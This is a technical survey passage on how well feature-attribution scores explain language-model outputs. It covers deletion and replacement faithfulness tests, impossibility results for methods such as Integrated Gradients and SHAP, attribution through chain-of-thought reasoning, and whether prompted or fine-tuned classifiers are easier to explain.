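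Hase and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Four of their datasets pair a document with a question or claim, which they never removed because it specifies how the model should process the document. *The Attribution Contract* says more generally that a test should perturb only the parts of the input that could receive scores, hold everything else fixed, and measure the same output that the scores explain. To test scores for the words of a review, researchers should leave the instruction, demonstrations and template unchanged. They can delete whole demonstrations when testing scores for demonstrations.

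This rule doesn't help much with the instruction itself. Removing the instruction shows whether the rest of the prompt is enough to set the task, not whether each word of the instruction influenced the answer. Measuring the difference in log-probability between the two labels helps somewhat, but it can't show whether the model is still doing the same task.

### Fifty random choices for every explanation

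In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2, LFM2, two Llama models, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and DeepSeek. They used four English datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, IMDB full reviews and AG News news items to sort by topic. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For 500 examples from each dataset, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

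```
retention = [ f(top tokens) − f(empty input) ] / [ f(full input) − f(empty input) ]
```

In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and with an empty input it is 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, so the two words preserve 79% of the full text's increase in probability over the empty input.

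Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the selected tokens beat 46 of the 50, their win rate is 92%. If the scores were random, the selected tokens should win about half the time. DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark also includes random baselines, although Basu and Chakraborty present it as lacking them. Basu and Chakraborty add a comparison for every example and a statistical test.

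They also used two operators. One deletes the unselected tokens. The other replaces them with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that give away a label. In the film example, replacement cuts the win rate from 92% to 44%, because "gorgeous" and "seductive" now have to compete with words such as "slow". The full experiments gave mixed results, as these win rates for attention scores show:

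| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, SST-2 | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Mistral, AG News | 51.7% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3.2, IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |

Llama-3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI appear faithful when tested by deletion but worse than random when tested by replacement, a gap of 44 points. Gradient scores for the same model and dataset hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. The 44-point gap is exceptional. Across seven models and three short-text datasets, the median gap was 1.7 points, and deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of the 21 combinations. On the long IMDB reviews, replacement gave attention the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded input, whereas replacement keeps its length.

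They recommend reporting both operators and trusting a result more when the two agree. This is sensible, though their direct check of it covers only four film-review examples. In those examples, gradients picked out words such as "a" rather than the adjectives, and both operators gave win rates of 0%.

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 used gradient scores. Basu and Chakraborty call scores with win rates this low "anti-faithful" and warn that they mislead users. That label is too strong for some of them, because half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the study's confidence intervals for results away from the extremes extend four or five points either way. Ties also count as losses. If one token of a five-token text is kept, two random choices would match a fifth of the time, so a random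 choice would have an expected win rate of 40%. GPT-2's 29.5% win rate for gradient scores on e-SNLI is much harder to explain by chance.

People had marked the words that justified each e-SNLI answer, so Basu and Chakraborty could compare faithfulness with plausibility. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, the correlation between an explanation's overlap with those words and its win rate was below 0.04 in absolute value. The comparison covers only one dataset, and win rates for single examples are noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, overlap with the marked words did not usefully predict which explanations would pass the test.

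Which method does better also depends on the proportion of tokens kept. For GPT-2 on German text, gradient scores beat attention by 54.5% to 47.2% when the top 10% of tokens were kept, but lost by 42.0% to 66.6% when the top half were kept. Across six of the study's languages, attention's win rate under deletion ranged from 15.8% for GPT-2 on French to 82.7% for Qwen on German.

#### How much this says about few-shot prompts

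The study reports no experiments with demonstrations. Its prompts put a template around a single item, much like zero-shot use, so the win rates do not measure how well attention or gradients score demonstrations. Prompts where we know which demonstration decides the answer, such as those of Ye and colleagues, test that more directly.

A smaller analysis varied the prompt wording for GPT-2 only. On SST-2, attention's win rate was 72.7% with the standard wording and 43.4% with a minimal one, and gradients replaced attention as the better method. On e-SNLI, gradients' win rate rose from 14.7% to 68.6% when the prompt asked for true, false or unknown. A method's faithfulness result with one prompt may therefore not hold with another.

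These numbers are unreliable because GPT-2 was often not doing the task. Its accuracy on e-SNLI was 31% to 34%, no better than guessing among three answers, and with one IMDB prompt it was 2%. The standard wording also got 72.7% on SST-2, while the same model and method got 60.6% in the main experiment, so something besides wording may have contributed to the spread. A capable current model might not vary as much.

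### What complete scores cannot reveal

Empirical tests like these evaluate one model at a time, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on whole families of methods. The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and are also linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of simpler functions, its scores are the sums of those functions' scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes Kernel SHAP, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

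Under these premises, the scores can be useless for inferring how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Any rule that answers yes or no from the scores has one guaranteed success rate when the correct answer is yes and another when it is no. The theorem shows that these two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

For example, suppose two models each take a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. Yet increasing x slightly from 2 raises the first output and lowers the second, and the identical scores don't reflect this difference. Linearity extends the problem to many inputs, because a model can be a sum of such functions,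 one for each input.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to finding features that a model relies on by mistake, and to advising people what to change to get a different decision. They do not prove that complete and linear methods always fail, and a particular model may be smooth enough for the scores to be a good guide. Their experiments used tables and images, so they do not show how often language models come near the worst case. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them, but they are reliable only for small changes. *The Attribution Contract* adds that Integrated Gradients is not complete on a mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem does not cover it there either, though this does not show that its scores are reliable.

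*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising because it concerns highly non-linear models. This seems unfair, since the example above needs only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also proves that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. In a few-shot prompt, whole demonstrations are natural groups, but scoring them this way doesn't resolve the overlap between demonstrations.

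Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first, then evaluating the model repeatedly on the changes that matter. Testing the model directly in this way may make a separate attribution score unnecessary.

### Using only changes the model was trained on

Repeated evaluation still has the problem of unfamiliar text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) responds with a stricter definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input (agreement), and the alterations must be of a kind that the model's training covered (validity). Under this definition, deleting scattered tokens from an ordinary language model's input cannot establish that the scores are faithful, because the model did not learn to treat a deletion as missing information.

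Mask tokens do not solve this for GPT-2 and most chat models, which, unlike BERT, are trained to predict the next token, without any masks. When Basu and Chakraborty used GPT-2's unknown-word or padding token in place of a mask on SST-2, the win rate for attention scores dropped to 13%, from about 60% under deletion.

Madsen and colleagues trained a different kind of model, Steerling-8B, which writes by filling in masked positions. Each training step hides a random share of the tokens, so the model learns to treat the mask as "no information here". They compute Integrated Gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline. This makes the baseline valid, but their claim that the whole path from baseline to input runs through trained states is too strong. As *The Attribution Contract* observes, the straight line between two embeddings passes through points that correspond to no real token.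 Replacing tokens with masks and rerunning the model would better ensure that the model only sees the kinds of input it was trained on.

The main drawback is that developers have to train the model this way, so the method offers little to someone who already uses a standard one. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. They also say that interpretability imposes a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. That claim is about a separate module that routes predictions through human-readable concepts and makes up 4% of the parameters, not about training on masked text. Hase and colleagues' 0.7-point loss of accuracy is a more direct estimate of the penalty from masked training, but it comes from fine-tuning BERT.

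Even a valid test does not solve the problem of missing instructions. A model trained with masks can detect that the first line of the sample prompt is hidden, but it can still infer the task from the demonstrations or settle on a different one. The test would be valid in Madsen and colleagues' sense, but a researcher would still have to work out whether the answer changed because the model interpreted the review differently or because it performed a different task.

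## What does a score mean when the model writes a whole answer?

A sentiment classifier has one output to explain for each review. A language model that writes a ten-token answer makes ten predictions, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the ten:

```
p(answer | prompt) = p(y_1 | prompt) · p(y_2 | prompt, y_1) · … · p(y_10 | prompt, y_1 … y_9)
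```

The generated prefix is therefore both output and input. A researcher has to decide whether the prefix can receive credit, and whether to explain one token or all ten. These decisions barely matter in the sample sentiment prompt, because the model generates only one token. They matter more when the answer is a sentence, and most when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

### Three questions about one translation

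*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, by Giang Nguyen of Guide Labs, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black." into "Le chien est noir." If a researcher asks which preceding tokens helped the model predict "noir", both the prompt and the French words already generated can receive credit. Integrated Gradients gives most of it to "Le chien est", which makes a word like "noir" likely to come next.

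The researcher may instead want to know which English word accounts for "noir". The prefix then stays in the model's input but receives no score. In Integrated Gradients, the French words keep their real embeddings along the whole path from the baseline, and only the prompt's embeddings change. The word "black" now gets the highest score.

To explain a whole translation, a researcher scores the words of the prompt by their contribution to the log-probability of the French sentence, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The word "dog" should get credit for "chien". To test these scores, the researcher deletes words from the prompt and recalculates the probability of the original French sentence. Letting the model write a new translation would instead test what it would have written without those words.

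Nguyen argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until researchers state five choices, which together he calls an attribution contract:

| Choice | "noir" from all earlier tokens | "noir" from the prompt | Whole sentence from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of the sentence |
| Conditioning (what stays fixed) | nothing | "Le chien est" | the French sentence |
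| Output | "noir" | "noir" | the sentence |
| Process | one token at a time | one token at a time | one token at a time |
| Eligible features | prompt and prefix | prompt | prompt |

Diffusion language models instead fill in masked positions over several rounds. When such a model completes "The capital of France is", a researcher could ask which round fixed "Paris" as the answer. That question doesn't apply to a model that writes from left to right.

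The contract exposes a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, though it does not determine which question to ask. Suppose a model summarizes a document and includes a fact that is not in it. A developer computes scores for the false word, finds most of the credit on the summary's earlier words, and concludes that the document did not contribute to the error. But the scores only show which tokens helped predict the next one. To find out whether a passage in the document contributed to the error, the developer would have to hold the summary so far fixed and score only the document. The first analysis suggests changing how the model generates text, while the second suggests changing the document.

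### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured these effects on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model, with 120 questions from Natural Questions. He computed Integrated Gradients from an all-zero baseline for the logit of each generated token. When every earlier token could receive credit, the generated prefix got 29% of the total and the question got 25%, even though answers were at most 16 tokens long.

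Hiding the prefix on the heat map would not solve the problem. When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and recomputed the scores, the ranking of the prompt tokens changed too. The old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would mean the same order), and their top-five lists had 56% of their tokens in common. A likely reason is that the original path blanks out the prefix along with the prompt, so the program measures the prompt's influence while the model's own answer is partly blanked out.

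#### Credit that goes to the first token

Much of the chat template's 36% fell on the beginning-of-sequence token, which receives a lot of attention inside the network. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) explains this as a way to avoid mixing too much information between the other tokens. A model trained with this token always in first place loses the effect when the token is removed, while a model trained without it develops a slightly weaker version at whatever token comes first.

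*BOS Summary* (2026) reports that a standard model's internal representation of this token is nearly the same for every input, so a high score there carries no information about a particular question. When the same study altered the models so that the token carried information about the prompt, attention shifted from the token to the question and the accompanying passage or image.

A simpler remedy for attribution is to treat the first token as fixed. If the baseline keeps that token's real embedding, Integrated Gradients gives it a score of exactly zero. Researchers should also leave the token in place during deletion tests, since removing it can disturb the model's attention whatever the prompt is about.

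#### Logit, log-probability or probability

The choice of number also affects the ranking, even for the same output token. With everything else unchanged, Nguyen compared three versions:

| Numbers compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The logit can differ from the other two because it doesn't depend on the competing tokens. If a word in the prompt raises every token's logit by 2, the logit of "noir" goes up by 2 while its probability stays the same.

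Integrated Gradients can rank input tokens differently for probability and log-probability, even though one always rises with the other. At any single point, the gradient of the probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so every token's gradient shrinks by the same factor and plain gradient scores would rank the tokens identically. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and p changes on the way. If p rises from 0.001 to 0.9, the probability version depends mostly on points near the real prompt, where p is large, while the log-probability version gives the early points full weight. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, because this model's architecture makes Integrated Gradients inaccurate.

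Log-probability is the natural choice for a whole answer because the tokens' log-probabilities add up to the answer's. For a single prediction, explaining more than one token's score may work better. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents gradient methods for explaining one logit, the model's full probability distribution and its uncertainty. In token-removal tests with six models and two datasets, the methods for the distribution and the uncertainty beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 cases.

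### A more elaborate score for the next token

Other researchers keep the next-token question and try to improve the method. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, object that a gradient can be zero even when removing a token would change the output. Their score combines three measurements:

```
HETA_i = flow_i · ( 0.5 · curvature_i + 0.5 · information_i )
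```

The flow term estimates token i's share of the information that attention carries to the predicting position, and these shares add up to 1 over all tokens. The curvature term uses second derivatives to measure how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. The information term compares the model's predictions for the next token with and without token i masked. All three terms are non-negative, so the score cannot show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely.

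HETA does not solve the problem of redundant demonstrations. If either of two demonstrations is enough, as in f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the output is flat around the full prompt, so its first and second derivatives are zero. Masking one demonstration also changes nothing, so HETA gives both demonstrations a score of zero, as erasure does.

In their tests, Pramanik and colleagues joined excerpts from stories to science passages that contained the answer to a question. They subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the science words that two OpenAI models had marked as relevant. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80, ReAGent 3.60 and Integrated Gradients −0.34. These scores are hard to interpret because, by the paper's definition, the attribution in a passage adds up to 1, so no method should be able to score above 1. HETA also led on three existing benchmarks, by factors of about two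 to six on GPT-J, but it requires a lot of computation. On the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, they computed second derivatives for only the last six layers.

### When the scores do not add up

Integrated Gradients loses completeness on OLMoE, meaning its scores no longer add up to the total change in output. This happens because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the prompt, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump.

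Gradients cannot capture a sudden jump in the output. Suppose the router switches experts halfway along the path, and the answer's probability jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. The probability is constant on both sides of the switch, so the gradient is zero at every point the program samples. The scores therefore add up to 0, although the probability rose by 0.6.

Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the real difference, as a percentage of that difference. On 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. When he made the model use, at every step, the experts it had chosen for the real prompt, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in a pilot, though the gap did not come close to zero with or without fixed experts. Fixing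 the experts also means that the scores leave out any influence the prompt had through the choice of experts.

The ranking can still be useful. A deletion test uses only the order of the scores, and a method may miss half of the total change and still rank the right tokens highest. This helps explain why Nguyen's rankings beat random ones for most generated tokens in the deletion and insertion tests. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly correlated with how well a ranking performed (−0.26 and −0.22). But beating a random order is a weak test, and it may have been especially weak here because the first token and the rest of the template could be removed.

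### When the model reasons before it answers

Given the prompt "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. How many are left?", a model might write "3 × 4 = 12. 12 − 2 = 10. The answer is 10." If a researcher deletes the sentence about the boxes and holds the reasoning fixed, the model will still predict "10" because the reasoning already contains the result. The deleted sentence scores close to zero, even though the calculation started with its numbers.

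Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied AttnLRP, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, to Qwen3-8B on questions that required retrieving several items from a long text. As the model's reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the credit for the final answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The proportion of key input tokens that ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. This ranking excluded the model's own tokens, so the longer reasoning had also made the scores of the input tokens less informative.

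#### Following the influence back: CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace credit through the reasoning with a method called CAGE. It applies an ordinary attribution method to each generated step, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. For the pens, with invented numbers, the result might be:

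| Step to explain | "3 boxes of 4" | "gives away 2" | "3 × 4 = 12" | "12 − 2 = 10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 1.0 | 0 | – | – |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| "The answer is 10" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The usual procedure takes the last row and discards the columns for generated text. That leaves 0.2 for "gives away 2" and nothing for the boxes. CAGE passes the credit on instead. The subtraction owes half its credit to "gives away 2" and half to the multiplication, which owes all of its own to the boxes. The answer therefore owes 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.4 to the boxes and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 to "gives away 2". If A is the full table of direct scores, written as a square matrix with empty rows for the prompt, one formula adds up every such path:

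```
total influence = A + A² + A³ + … = A (I − A)⁻¹
```

Here I is the identity matrix. The prompt's scores for any one step always add up to 1. This is convenient, but if the model recalls a fact from its training and writes it down, CAGE still assigns all the credit for that step to the prompt. CAGE also removes negative scores, so it doesn't show evidence against an answer. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values passed along many steps would cancel out or change sign unpredictably. Their results got much worse when they either allowed negative scores or stopped requiring scores to add up to 1.

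CAGE was tested with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. For arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, coverage was the fraction of necessary sentences that got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. Coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with simple erasure on Qwen 3 4B, but fell from 0.16 to 0.15 with Integrated Gradients on Llama 3 8B.

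The 40% gain is in coverage, although the paper's abstract presents it as a gain in faithfulness. Coverage suits a method that spreads credit along many paths. The irrelevant sentences were also easy to recognize, since they read "Unrelated sentence." Deletion tests are better evidence, and CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

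#### Removing one step at a time: AttriCoT

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), an IBM Research paper from an ICML workshop, scores the links between steps more directly. Its method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt, the reasoning and the answer into units such as sentences. It removes one unit at a time, runs the model on the rest and records the average log-probability per token of every later unit. Each run shows how one removal affects all the later text, so 50 units take about 50 runs.

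AttriCoT then fits a linear formula to the results. When it removes only one unit at a time and applies no penalty for large weights, the formula fits exactly and each weight is an erasure score. The scores therefore share erasure's weakness with redundancy. In the pens example, the model could use the prompt to recover a "12" removed from the reasoning, or use the "12" in the reasoning if the prompt were removed, so both might score low. AttriCoT also scores only direct links, so finding a prompt sentence's total influence on the answer would still require combining the links as CAGE does.

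Wei and colleagues compared the rankings by removing up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-ranked first, and measuring how much the log-probability of a later unit fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT beat the best version of its closest competitor, Thought Anchors, by 3% to 19% on four reasoning models. It also outperformed Thought Anchors on almost all combinations of model and dataset in four other benchmarks. Asking a language model to rank the units worked much less well. Doubling the number of runs by also removing pairs of units improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%.

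The test favours AttriCoT because both remove units and measure the log-probability of the text the model wrote, whereas Thought Anchors measures changes in the whole distribution over possible tokens. Thought Anchors does slightly worse than AttriCoT on Qwen3-8B but slightly better on logic puzzles with the same model, which suggests that the two methods perform similarly.

The prompt's influence, as measured by these scores, also changed as the models wrote. It was high in the first steps, declined, and rose again between about halfway and four fifths of the way through the output. The second peak came later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models go back to the question to check an answer they have found, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

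#### Long reasoning and long conversations

Applying an attribution method to every token of a long chain of reasoning can take hours. Pan and colleagues reduce this time with FlashTrace, which treats a whole stretch of text as one target. It first scores everything that led to the answer. It then combines the reasoning tokens into a new target, weighted by their scores, and repeats the process. This made it more than 130 times as fast as earlier methods.

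*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated steps and can explain the reasoning and the answer together. The method runs the model on the original prompt and on a version with the chosen tokens masked, keeping the response fixed. It then works backwards through the network, replacing each gradient with the actual change in output divided by the change in input. For Sundararajan and colleagues' function that levels off at 1, the gradient at an input of 2 is zero, but this ratio is (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. Multiplying the ratio by the input change of 2 gives the full credit of 1. The scores keep their signs and add up to the measured change.

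On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best deletion results of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On problems that required following a chain of variable assignments, it found 88% of the relevant tokens, compared with 77% for FlashTrace. The scores in that test explained only the answer, but in others, including the deletion tests, they explained the entire response. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a one-word answer, scores for the entire response mostly explain the reasoning, including any digressions that had no effect on the answer.

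Conversations create the same difficulty, since a model's reply may depend on its own earlier summary of something the user said. In an example from *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), an airline agent promises that insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution points to the previous message, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The promise is based on the health reason the customer gave several turns earlier. Tang and colleagues apply an attribution method to the reply, then to each of the model's earlier messages that scored highly, and continue until they reach text the model did not write. Across four open models, the share of original sources they found rose from 11–38% to 82–94%.

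The transcripts included conversations by GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public, so an open model had to stand in for it. For those conversations, the traces show where the information in a reply could have come from, but GPT-4.1 may have relied on different passages.

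## Are prompted models easier to explain than fine-tuned ones?

A developer who needs a text classifier can prompt a large language model or fine-tune a smaller one such as BERT, and may have to explain its decisions either way. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) favours fine-tuned models where explanations matter, because established methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients suit them. It describes prompting as comparatively opaque because the explanation is usually a justification that the model writes itself. But attribution methods also work on a prompted model if the developer has its weights. Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of model directly and concluded that prompting was the better choice if training data was scarce.

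### The first direct comparison

Zhou and colleagues say they were the first to compare the quality of attribution scores from prompted and fine-tuned models. They used BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to label tweets as positive or negative and to judge the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. They trained each model on sets of six sizes, from eight examples to the full 12,000 tweets or 549,000 sentence pairs.

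The fine-tuned models had a new output layer for the task's classes. The prompted models filled in a blank, such as after "It was" or, for e-SNLI, between the two sentences. Zhou and colleagues scored the words of the tweet or sentence pair with last-layer attention weights, Integrated Gradients, and Shapley values estimated by sampling.

The plausibility test measured how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked as reasons for the label. The faithfulness test masked the highest-scored 10% of the words, then 20% and so on, and measured how quickly the model's performance fell.

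With 8 or 32 training examples, attribution scores from prompted models were significantly more plausible than those from fine-tuned models on both tasks. The difference was not significant with the two largest training sets, although Zhou and colleagues write that the trend "reverses" as the training set grows. On faithfulness, fine-tuned models explained with Shapley sampling did better than prompted models at every training size.

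Shapley sampling also gave significantly more plausible scores than the other two methods. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) found a similar order on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. When BERT sorted messages into 20 topics, Shapley values had a comprehensiveness of 0.89, compared with 0.69 for LIME, 0.44 for attention weights and 0.22 for Integrated Gradients. Shapley values, like erasure, have an advantage in comprehensiveness tests, but this doesn't explain why they agreed better with the words people had marked.

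### Eight examples in Vicuna's prompt

Zhou and colleagues' few-shot test on Vicuna was small, with 100 items from each dataset. They compared the model with a prompted RoBERTa-large that had used eight training examples to adjust its bias terms, a small fraction of its weights. Higher numbers are better for plausibility, and lower ones for faithfulness:

| Measure | Dataset | Model | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
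|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Tweets | RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Plausibility | Tweets | Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Plausibility | e-SNLI | RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Plausibility | e-SNLI | Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Faithfulness | Tweets | RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Faithfulness | Tweets | Vicuna | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Faithfulness | e-SNLI | RoBERTa | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
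| Faithfulness | e-SNLI | Vicuna | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Shapley sampling was the best method in all four Vicuna rows but in none of the four RoBERTa rows, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the others is too strong. Several of the gaps are only 0.01 or 0.02, which means little with 100 items. Vicuna's attention weights did especially badly on plausibility, with 0.43 on e-SNLI compared with 0.476 for random scores in the main experiment.

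Zhou and colleagues suggest that their findings apply to large language models. The Vicuna test supports this only for the ranking of attribution methods. It didn't include a fine-tuned Vicuna, so it can't show whether prompting makes a large model easier to explain.

Leaving the demonstrations unscored was a particular problem for the tweets. Vicuna's instruction is to give the sentiment as "yes" or "no", but only the demonstrations show which one means positive.

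### Prompting, or just knowing the task?

Something other than prompting may have made the scores more plausible in the main comparison, because Zhou and colleagues trained the prompted models too, and two of their three prompting methods adjusted every weight. With the full training set, a prompted BERT had learned from the same half a million sentence pairs as a fine-tuned one.

The two models still differed in their output layer. A prompted BERT reuses the layer that predicts missing words, and it has already learned in pretraining that "great" is likely to follow a happy tweet and the words "It was". A fine-tuned BERT starts with an untrained output layer and has to learn from eight tweets what each output means. If it has barely learned the task, its attribution scores are unlikely to match the words people marked. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that prompted models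 learn the task faster.

Evidence from chat models fits this explanation. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024, *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*) prompted Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Before fine-tuning, the models got 31% to 38% of e-SNLI answers right, about the rate expected from guessing among three answers. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy considerably and made gradient norm and input times gradient agree better with human-marked words in 16 of 18 combinations of model, dataset and method. For Llama-2 on e-SNLI, agreement for input times gradient rose from 35% to 46%.

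In both this study and Zhou and colleagues', the models that were better at the task gave the more plausible scores. Here those were the fine-tuned models, which is why the result looks like the opposite of Zhou and colleagues'. On FEVER, the dataset of claims to verify, agreement rose and fell with accuracy over ten rounds of training, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.97 for input times gradient. On a set of medical biographies, where the models were already 83% to 90% accurate, fine-tuning had a less consistent effect, and Llama-2's agreement fell by about 2 points.

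Many things change in a model as it trains, so a correlation during training is not proof. Still, we should not expect the advantage that Zhou and colleagues found for prompting at eight examples to persist when both models do the task well. A current model can probably do e-SNLI without fine-tuning, so a new comparison would need to match the models on accuracy.

### Why the faithfulness results are hard to compare

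Faithfulness tests based on masking have another problem when they compare two models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate it with two models that add up four inputs:

```
model A = 0.2·x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₃ + 0.4·x₄
model B = 0.0·x₁ + 0.1·x₂ + 0.7·x₃ + 0.2·x₄
```

When every input is 1, both models output 1, and the multipliers are perfectly faithful attribution scores. If we remove the inputs one at a time, highest score first, model A's output falls by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four steps, an average of 0.75. Model B's falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Model B's explanation seems more faithful only because model B relies on fewer inputs.

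Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the best and worst results that any ranking could achieve for a given model and input:

```
normalized result = (result − worst) / (best − worst)
```

Model A's possible results range from 0.50 to 0.75 and model B's from 0.35 to 0.90, so after the correction both explanations get a perfect 1. Trying every ranking is impossible for long texts, so the correction uses a search that keeps only the most promising rankings at each step. In experiments with twelve classifiers, it sometimes changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations.

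Zhou and colleagues knew that raw results were not comparable between models, so they divided each result by the highest possible performance and plotted it relative to the result of masking the human-marked words first. Neither step accounts for the results that the best and worst possible rankings would give for each model. The advantage of fine-tuned models with Shapley sampling could therefore mean that their attribution scores were more accurate, or that the models relied on fewer words. Comparisons between attribution methods on the same model are safer, because the best and worst possible results are the same for every method.

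Fayyaz and colleagues found an extreme case in which Mistral and Llama-2, before fine-tuning, gave the same answer to nearly every e-SNLI item. Masking all of the input words never changed their answers, so no attribution method could have passed the masking test. After fine-tuning, masking everything changed 69% of Mistral's answers and 57% of Llama-2's.

On the medical biographies, fine-tuning had the reverse effect. Masking the words that input times gradient ranked highest changed 29% of Llama-3's answers before fine-tuning and 19% after. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more clues, so masking some of them changed fewer answers. That would make the model more robust, and the attribution scores might be as accurate as before.

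### Later comparisons

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Zhou and colleagues' design on a current model. A clean version would apply the same attribution methods to a model prompted without any training and to a fine-tuned copy of it.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study in subject. It used models to rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts from 1 to 7. It explained fine-tuned encoders such as BERT with SHAP, but asked each of nine prompted models, including Qwen3 235B, to list the ten sentences that had influenced it most. The paper concludes that SHAP is much more faithful than the models' own lists. This comparison can't show which kind of model is easier to explain, because the type of model and the type of explanation changed together.

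The averages for models tested on their own explanations don't show a clear gap between encoders and prompted models either. Removing all ten sentences lowered the rating by about 0.05 to 0.33 points for the encoders and 0.03 to 0.39 for the prompted models, with the largest drop for Qwen3 235B. The encoders were also poor models to explain, because even the best of them had an average error of 0.96 points, the same as giving every transcript the median rating.

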